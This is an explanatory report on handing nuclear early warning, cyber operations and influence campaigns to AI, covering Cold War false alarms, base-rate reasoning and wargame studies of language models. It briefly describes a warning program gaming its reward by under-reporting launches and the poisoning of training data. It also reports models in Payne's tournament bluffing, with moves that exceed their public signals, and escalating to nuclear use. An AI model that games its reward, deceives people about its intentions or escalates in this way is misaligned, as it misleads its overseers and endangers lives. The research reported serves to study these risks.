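# Handing nuclear weapons, hacking and influence campaigns to AI: what is lost and how small errors become catastrophes

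## What it means to hand control to an AI system

Delegation means letting a machine carry out a step of a decision that a person used to carry out. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American nuclear command system, traces military delegation to the 1950s, when the United States began using computers to process radar data on approaching bombers. Artificial intelligence (AI) lets machines take over more kinds of steps, and states and companies now use it in three fields where a mistake can kill a great many people.

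This report covers nuclear weapons, cyber operations and influence campaigns. A cyber operation enters, spies on or damages another party's computer systems. An influence campaign is an organised and often covert effort to change what a population believes or does.

### Five steps of a decision

Decisions in all three fields have the same five steps: sensing what is happening, assessing what it means, deciding what to do, acting, and correcting the action if it was wrong.

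| Step | Nuclear alert | Cyber operation | Influence campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engine and radars track the object | Software scans a network for machines and weak points | Analysts or software follow what people read, post and believe |
| Assess | Officers judge whether the signal is an attack, and whose | Operators work out what a machine controls and what would stop if it failed | Planners work out which groups a message could move |
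| Decide | A national leader chooses whether and how to respond | A commander approves a target and an effect | An official approves a message, an audience and the accounts that will carry it |
| Act | Crews check the order and launch | Code copies, alters or destroys data, or shuts equipment down | Accounts publish, reply and repeat |
| Correct | Commanders turn bombers back; nobody can call back a missile | Operators withdraw the code and repair the damage, if they can find every copy | Operators delete the posts; readers keep what they have read |

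Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect an unbearable response. It works only if the victim can still retaliate after a first strike, so states hide missiles in submarines and bury them in hardened silos. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. American doctrine requires NC3 to ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, though meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet.

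Hays traces how this system would handle an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared satellites would probably detect it first. The rules call for confirmation from a second, independent kind of sensor, usually radar, so that one faulty instrument cannot raise the alarm alone. Officers then hold a series of conferences over secure lines, first to judge the warning data, then to bring in the president and senior commanders, and finally to oversee the sending of orders. The president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, proves his identity with codes on a card and picks from a set of prepared options. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message. Two authorised people must independently confirm the message before anyone acts on it, and most of the weapons have electronic locks that open only with the right code. Hays notes that the designers of the locks deliberately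 added delay to allow a last human check.

A state under nuclear attack has 15 to 30 minutes to respond if the missiles come from another continent, and only a few minutes if they come from a nearby submarine or base. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. It is appealing because a state that waits may lose its silos, and dangerous because firing on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. The US Departments of Defense and State tend to call this option "launch under attack", while Hays keeps that phrase for waiting until the first warheads explode. Neighbouring states have even less time. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that, during the conflict with India in May 2025, Pakistan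 had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody fired a nuclear weapon, but one of the Indian strikes hit an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Such a strike can cause escalation, a move to a more violent or more threatening level of conflict.

### The machines in question

Much of the AI in military use is narrow, such as a program trained on examples to tell a missile's heat from sunlight on a cloud. Two broader kinds matter more for the later steps of a decision. The first is the language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes plans in ordinary language. There have been very few nuclear crises, so developers have almost no data for training a specialised nuclear adviser, and Su and colleagues write that this shortage pushes them towards language models. The second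 is the AI agent, a system usually built around a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. An agent can try to break into a network as well as describe how to do it.

Both kinds can fail because they break down, because an attacker compromises them, or because of misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its operators intended. For example, if developers reward a warning program for raising few false alarms, it may learn to report few launches of any kind. It will then seem to perform very well until a real launch occurs. This fault is hard to find by checking for malfunctions, because the program is working as it was trained to.

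### Degrees of delegation

At each of the five steps, the people in charge can hand over more or less control. In decision support, the mildest form, the system sorts information or proposes options but has no authority to act. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, while with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. Full automation hands over the most control, because no person takes part once the system is running.

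If the person responsible does nothing, whether from doubt, exhaustion or a dead telephone line, a system with a person in the loop takes no action, while a system with a person on the loop goes ahead. Supervision from on the loop therefore depends on a person who can notice, understand and intervene before the machine acts, which is difficult because many military systems were built precisely because people are too slow.

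Each step in a process has its own degree of delegation, so a single product can support several degrees. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (September 2026), the Defense Innovation Unit invited companies to offer the Pentagon software that merges satellite images, radar, video and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software must produce this picture within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The specification calls for alerts that support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". If a company delivers that, a commander could move from one degree of delegation to the next by changing an order or a setting, and an outside observer would see no new equipment.

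Governments have not agreed on what "human control" means. Most nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear use in some form, but Su and colleagues found that each understands the phrase differently, and it might cover either arrangement. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon avoids the phrase and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", partly because, it argues, nobody steers a weapon continuously from launch to impact.

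### Influence without authority

An AI system with no formal power can still determine the outcome, because the person who holds that power acts on the information and options he is given. In a nuclear alert, software that filters sensor data determines which signals an officer sees. If software labels one of those signals a probable missile, the first conference starts from that assessment. If software also drafts the options, the president chooses among them, and with ten minutes left he is unlikely to come up with another. All of these uses count as decision support, and a human still gives the order.

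The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that it is unclear what meaningful human control consists of when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has sped events up so much that they need more AI to keep pace. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, describes how people rely too much on a fluent system (automation bias, discussed further in the section on human supervision). An officer who should be making the final decision remains formally in the loop but ends up merely watching the machine make it.

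An enemy can also influence a president's decision by corrupting the data used to train a warning system, without having access to the launch codes.

Hays makes a respectable case that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, leaving time for longer conferences among more people and restoring some of the deliberation that missiles took away. The argument holds if commanders use the extra time to think, but nothing in the software requires them to. Better detection also doesn't answer the hardest question, which is whether a launch is a threat. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge this. Agahi's warning comes from a conventional war, the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, greatly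 shortening targeting. Agahi cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, in cautioning against reliance on AI-generated assessments when nobody has properly checked the underlying intelligence.

### Why hacking and persuasion count as physical power

This report covers hacking alongside nuclear weapons because a cyber operation can do physical harm even though it moves only data. Computers open and close the breakers in a power grid, and a hospital that loses its records, laboratory systems and drug orders has to turn patients away. Someone who can send or block commands to these systems can cut the power to a city or shut an emergency ward from another continent.

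Armed forces use cyber and physical force together. Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, told the Senate that the command had combined "cyber effects" with the American military operation in Venezuela. Nuclear doctrine also links the two. Su and colleagues list a 2017 French strategic review, which accepted that cyber incidents could lead towards the nuclear threshold. They also list a 2018 American review, which kept open a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", which analysts take to include cyber attacks.

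An army fights because soldiers believe that their orders are genuine and worth obeying, and a crowd gathers or storms a building because enough people believe the same thing on the same day. Whoever controls what they believe indirectly controls where they go. Persuasion is far less reliable than cutting a cable, since people ignore most of what anyone tells them. But a false report that an attack has begun needs to convince only a few people if they are the right ones.

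### How far AI has come by late 2026

**Nuclear forces.** American early-warning systems are semi-automated, and human operators interpret their output, according to Agahi. The Federation of American Scientists says that simpler forms of AI are already used in early-warning sensors, which are part of a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system with more than 200 components. It also says that the agency in charge of US warheads uses AI to model how they age. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) mention AI in NC3 cybersecurity and judge that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

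US Strategic Command, which directs the country's nuclear forces, has been open about wanting to use more AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that it "will use" AI to speed up human decision-making and needed data scientists to do so. He promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, so the promise covers the assessment as well as the launch order. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

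Several other American projects are plans or prototypes. The Defense Innovation Unit was still seeking bids for its threat-merging software in September 2026. Northrop Grumman, an arms manufacturer, was developing a program in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks. The Air Force wants a single AI interface to the maintenance records of its Minuteman III missiles, a use far removed from any launch decision. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* describes those records as scattered across 60 disconnected systems.

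Much less is public about the other eight nuclear-armed states:

- **Russia.** In November 2026 the deputy defence minister, Dmitry Shcherbinin, said that AI to help with battlefield decisions was entering the armed forces and that some of it was undergoing combat trials, according to Sputnik's *俄国防部：用于战场决策的人工智能正引入俄武装力量并接受实战检验* (2026). Sputnik is a state outlet, and the statement concerns the battlefield, so it is poor evidence about nuclear forces in either direction.
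- **China.** Su and colleagues describe a growing network of warning radars and satellites but found no direct link between it and AI. American officials say that China may be moving to launch on warning. A retired Chinese missile officer has put the country's reaction time at "within a few minutes".
- **India and Pakistan.** India's cruise missiles in the 2025 conflict carried AI-based guidance, a documented use in a conventional weapon with obvious nuclear implications. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan now has a strong incentive to automate its own response, which is a forecast.
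- **France and Britain** have joined the United States in statements on human control, which reveal little about what their systems contain.
- **Israel and North Korea**, like Russia and India, have taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces.

**Cyber operations.** AI has gone further along the five steps here and is already taking action. AI agents carried out break-ins in 2025 and 2026, which the section on cyber operations examines. Sutton (2026), in testimony to Congress on American cyber policy, called AI a force that is "fundamentally reshaping the strategic environment". Official accounts are less clear about who has delegated what. Rudd's remarks on Venezuela, for instance, establish that hackers supported a military operation, but not whether AI had any part in their work. Hays reports that the Pentagon's research agency is developing autonomous agents to defend military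 networks, because they can find and repair a disruption faster than people can.

**Influence campaigns.** Official use of AI is least documented here, since the sponsors of a covert campaign have every reason to hide it. The best evidence comes from the companies whose products they use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points to a September 2026 report by Anthropic, an AI developer, with evidence that state and non-state actors had tried to use advanced AI for cyber, influence and military purposes. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at Strategic Command, who wants the United States to understand the information environment "as a battlespace in its own right". According to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026), Correll told an audience in Tampa that controlling information may come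 to matter as much as controlling terrain. His remarks describe a priority but do not establish that American forces have let AI choose a message or an audience.

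## Nuclear attack warning: false alarms and what AI would change

In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and set off a false alarm of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Nobody has yet launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm. In the best-documented cases, somebody had information that the warning display didn't show, and those cases are a good guide to what AI could take over and what it would miss.

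### From the sensors to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) is the fullest public description of the American warning chain. It reports two senators' investigation of a pair of false alarms in June 1980. The system compared each infrared signature, the pattern of heat that a satellite picked up, with those of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, so operators accepted many false detections to keep the system sensitive enough to miss no launch.

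The data went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, was inside a mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was in Nebraska. The Pentagon had its own post and a backup in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radar for spotting submarine missiles fed all four posts directly. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays for submarine attacks, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD's computers.

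Any sign of a threat started a conference call among the duty officers. They held 1,544 routine calls in 1979, and 78 more about detections that might threaten North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater list four of these for 1979 and 1980, set off by a falling rocket body, a computer test, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. Nobody had ever convened the last level, which would have brought in the president.

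The first of the four suggests how little information a president would have had. Odom (1979) described it to his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have called in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the country's top general. He did not, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom could have put the president on the line at once, but the president would have had only "uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made".

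### Test data and a 46-cent chip

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, the source was software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. Engineers never reproduced the fault. Newspapers blamed an operator who had loaded a training tape, and the incident is still named after the tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, put the cost of the test site NORAD built afterwards at $16 million.

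The warning was convincing because it had the signatures of an all-out attack, which earlier false warnings had lacked, as Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Officers could tell it was false because NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, while the radars were working normally and registered none, and the satellites had recorded no launches. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), that officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. They judged the alarm false in under six minutes, by Brown's account, or eight, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear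 war, though Carter was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces did. Brown's memo was written much closer to the events, though he was also defending his own department.

To check that its communication lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a blank attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

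*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. By 2:27 the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the display cleared. Then it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called the first conference at 2:39 and raised it to a threat assessment at 2:49, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The conference closed at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

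Officers told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every post had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and they differed between posts. The senators concluded that the human part of the system had worked and that the United States had never been close to nuclear war. But the auditors told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" (GAO, 1985).

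Podvig concludes from the 32 minutes that a human in the loop guarantees little. Officers who believed there was no attack kept working through their checklists for half an hour. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment and succeeded in reproducing the fault, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Much of this happened because SAC's instructions required the duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards SAC told him that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors. NORAD also installed a screen that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other posts.

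One of these alarms nearly reached the president. In former CIA director Robert Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. with a call reporting 250 missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to June 1980.

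### Moscow in 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new set of Soviet satellites. The system reported one American launch and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traces the probable cause to sunlight reflected from clouds. The designers had chosen orbits from which the satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the equinox, however, the sun could line up with the satellite and a missile field in Montana. High clouds there probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, and the computer counted more missiles as different clouds caught the sun.

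Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the reliability of the alert "highest". He doubted it because he had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, he knew the system had flaws, and the alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks more cleanly than he thought possible. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, but this proved little in the first minutes because Soviet ground radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning. Petrov made up his mind in less than five minutes, according to a note added to a reprint, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001). He reported a malfunction, although he said thirty years later that the odds of the alert being real had been 50-50. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes, by which time any warheads would have landed.

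Petrov probably didn't prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, despite popular accounts. The alert went up the chain of command automatically, whatever he did. Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that nobody would have launched anything on that information. Soviet leaders would have given the final order only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

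The sensors worked properly in the alarm of 25 January 1995. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station tracked a four-stage rocket off Norway that flew like an American Trident II submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. The scientists had notified Russia, but the message never made it up the chain of command, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase*.

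The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin during the rocket's flight of about 20 minutes, and he activated the briefcase that links a Russian leader to the nuclear forces. According to the Nuclear Museum, this is the only known time a Russian leader has done so, and the exact sequence of events remains unknown. A former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", a judgement that Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions. There is good reason to doubt it, because Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock, so Yeltsin could probably tell that no large attack was under way.

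The knowledge that exposed one of these false alarms would often have been useless in another. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles would have supported the 1979 alarm, which showed hundreds. People recognized that alarm as false because sensors detected no missiles, but the same check would not have helped in 1995, when a radar was tracking a real rocket and somebody had failed to pass on the notice that explained it. There are also too few of these good outcomes to measure how reliable people are, and none of them came during a war between nuclear powers.

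### How often an alarm is right

An officer has good reason to doubt an alarm before looking at a single sensor, because nuclear attacks are so rare. The base rate is how often an event happens before any particular warning is considered. Bayes' rule combines it with the quality of the warning system:

P(attack, given an alarm) = P(alarm, given an attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

P(alarm) includes both true and false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack comes on 1 day in 1,000,000, the system detects 99.9% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 101 would be real. The table changes one or two of these invented numbers at a time.

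| Illustrative case | Chance of attack on a given day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, quiet times | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | about 9% |
| Original system, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | about 91% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | about 99% |

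The first and third rows describe the same machine and differ only in the assumed chance of attack. If leaders believe that chance is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000,000, they will be 91% confident in an alarm that has a 1% chance of being right. This mistake is easy to make when tensions are high, as they were when Petrov's alarm sounded. Soviet fighters had just shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion. Better equipment doesn't correct this mistake, and the last row suggests that it could make things worse, because leaders will find a false alarm more convincing if false alarms are rare.

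A second, independent sensor helps far more. If it is equally accurate, is working, and detects nothing, the probability of an attack in the crisis case falls from 91% to about 1%. Officers in 1979 and 1980 in effect made this calculation when they checked the direct feeds. The check works only if the two sensors can't fail for the same reason.

The invented false-alarm rate is also generous. There were four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, an average of one every 137 days. With false alarms that frequent and the same base rate for quiet times, the chance that a conference was responding to a real attack would be about 1 in 7,300.

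### What machine learning lacks

A machine-learning program learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. There are many examples of missile launches. During the Cold War the American warning centre received data on up to 600 real launches a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. But there are no recorded nuclear missile attacks on a country with a warning system, so a developer who wants a program to recognise one has to train it on simulations. The program will then learn whatever the simulations' designers assumed about how an enemy would behave.

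Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 alarm for a real attack, because a realistic exercise imitates everything the sensors would report in one. This depends on where the false data enter the system. In 1979 they reached NORAD's display while the direct sensor feeds stayed normal, so a program with access to those feeds could have caught the mismatch, as the officers did. If the test data had replaced the feeds, Lin would be right, and only someone who knew from outside the system that a test was running could have recognized the false alarm.

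Such programs also become unreliable when conditions differ from those in their training data. In 1983 the Soviet satellites had only just entered service, and no engineer had allowed for sunlight reflecting off clouds. Russia has since recorded many such natural effects, and a program trained on those records would probably reject that reflection, but it would be no better prepared for the next surprise. A war would bring many surprises at once, such as damaged sensors and unfamiliar types of missile. Lin adds that people can sometimes guess at what lies beyond their knowledge, while an AI has only its data and the framework it was given.

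To deceive the warning system, an enemy could build a decoy that gives off heat like a missile's, or try to make a missile's heat resemble something harmless. Unlike clouds, which trigger false alarms by accident, an enemy could keep adjusting the design until it worked. Hart and Goldwater worried in 1980 that a real attack might begin with erroneous data, which would leave the staff searching for a fault as the missiles arrived.

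A learning program usually attaches a confidence score to its output. A score of 90% is meaningful if the program is right in nine out of ten such cases over many cases. Nobody can check this for nuclear attacks, and earlier warning systems gave high ratings to false alarms. The radar in October 1979 reported "high confidence", and the Soviet computer in 1983 reported the "highest" reliability. The illustrative figures above would be just as hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a system gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, its owners would have to run it unchanged for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. To show that it detects 99.9% of attacks, they would need about 3,000 attacks and no misses. Engineers can simulate that many attacks, but the test would only measure how well the program handles simulations.

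An officer also cannot easily question the program. In June 1980 SAC's staff could telephone NORAD, where people could look at what the sensors were reporting. Podvig asks what would have happened if the display had shown a sophisticated AI's assessment. A call to NORAD might not have settled anything, because the officers there might not have known how the program reached that assessment. Automation bias would also have made SAC's staff less inclined to call.

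### The case for AI in warning

Supporters of AI in warning can accept most of this, because they mainly want AI for narrower jobs. Agahi argues that satellites and radars now produce more data than analysts may be able to process in a crisis. One such job is sensor fusion, which combines readings from many instruments into one account of an object. Northrop Grumman's filter for false tracks uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile, and other software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. AI can also look for odd patterns in the readings that point to a broken sensor, which matters because technical failures have caused several past false alarms.

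Automated cross-checking would have helped in some of the historical cases. A program that compared NORAD's figures with the direct feeds could have flagged the 1980 fault within seconds, before any bomber crew had started an engine. In 1995 software could have matched the radar track to the scientists' notice, if somebody had entered it. But simpler measures can provide much of the same benefit. After 1980 NORAD added ordinary programs that checked each outgoing message for errors, and the Soviet Union added a second viewing angle to deal with reflections.

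The other promised benefit of AI is faster analysis. In 1979 officers noticed anomalies within a minute and needed up to five more to be sure, so AI might have saved a few minutes. That would be a large gain against a missile from a nearby submarine. Faster analysis would have saved almost no time on 3 June 1980, because the officers already believed the alarm was false and spent the half hour on procedure.

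There are other ways to gain time. Lin points out that a state that gave up its silo-based missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether a state should give them up. Participants in a workshop reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) wanted AI compared with such alternatives before anyone adopted it. Some also feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and leave leaders with less time than before.

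Lin weighs the costs and benefits and accepts many uses of AI in nuclear forces. He thinks the published debate dwells on the dangers and covers only a small part of the subject, since AI is another way of programming computers and nuclear forces use computers everywhere. He favours uses with low stakes, clear standards for judging the results, time for a person to review them, and a way to isolate the system if it fails. Predicting which missile parts will soon wear out meets all of these conditions. He also lists combining sensor data from one region as possibly helpful, though he says AI might resolve conflicting signals faster or might produce more false ones.

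The workshop's participants similarly thought AI was most useful where there are real data, clear measures of success and human checks. They considered the older, rule-based programs that merge early-warning data among the lower-stakes uses. That seems right as long as a program only reports an object's track, but no one can test a program's conclusion that an attack is under way.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has published a more ambitious proposal. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues for using AI models to predict how an adversary would react to American moves. The predictions would be one input among several, and the models would have no authority to act. In his invented example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, and the model estimates a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on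 the American base in Guam. He writes that it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they predict better than people do.

It is very hard to tell whether they do, because there are so few past crises to check them against. The prediction would also affect how officers read a later alarm, because it amounts to an estimate of the base rate. If they took the chance of attack to be 10%, any alarm from the original system in the table would make an attack look 99.9% certain.

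## Language models as advisers in a nuclear crisis

In a nuclear crisis, staff could ask a language model what an adversary's latest move means, how the adversary would respond to a given reply, and which reply to recommend. There is no public record of anyone doing this in a real crisis, so researchers test language models in wargames (simulated conflicts) or ask them to pick a course of action in a written scenario. In the best-known wargame, the models made nuclear threats or worse in every game, but in the largest set of written scenarios they hardly ever chose to use a nuclear weapon. Much of this difference probably comes from how researchers built the tests.

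### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) designed a wargame that later studies adapted. One language model played all eight invented nations. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models tested escalated, in patterns the researchers found hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out that the worst of the five, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the kind they prefer.

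In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a US-China wargame with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera's design to examine legal risk and regional bias.

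### A tournament of three models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army.

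On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intended move and an actual move. The two could differ, so Payne could measure how often the model bluffed. Both sides moved at the same time, so each chose without seeing the other's signal or move for that turn.

The players chose their moves from an escalation ladder, a list of 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory roughly in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached or passed each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are for military targets on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

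| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Claude threatened cities most often but never attacked them. At low levels of escalation, its moves matched its signals 84% of the time. At higher levels, 60% to 70% of its moves went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt. Gemini's moves matched its signals only half the time at every level.

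Many accounts of the tournament say that models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Payne's paper uses the 95% figure twice, with different meanings. In one passage it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In a later passage it is the share of games with tactical nuclear use. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), has the signalling figure in its headline and quotes Payne on tactical use further down.

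Both statements can be true, since 95% of 21 games is 20 games. The figure for tactical use is higher than any single model's rate because a game counts if either side reaches that level. But the category is too broad, because Payne counts every move from a limited nuclear strike upwards as tactical use, and two of the higher rungs are only threats. One targets major cities and demands surrender, and the other is a last warning before a strategic strike. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike is therefore at most 95%.

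Another widely repeated number has a similar problem. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In the paper, that figure covers every nuclear-level move, including mere signals. For strikes and more severe moves, the paper gives a de-escalation rate of 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. These corrections make the models' nuclear threats look even less effective.

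Nine of the 21 games had no deadline, only a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory when it arrived won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, then won six of eight games with a deadline. It reached the tactical level in 17% of open-ended games and in every deadline game. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it ordered a limited strike.

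Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome. A developer who tested it only in open-ended scenarios would have judged it far more cautious than it was. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines. In one, the model received intelligence reports that the enemy was about to launch, and a prompt stating that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines. He also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of this scenario, when the game did not enforce the deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

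**Accidents.** To imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts, the simulation gave each nuclear-level move a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced by one that was one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Eighteen of the 21 games had at least one accident.

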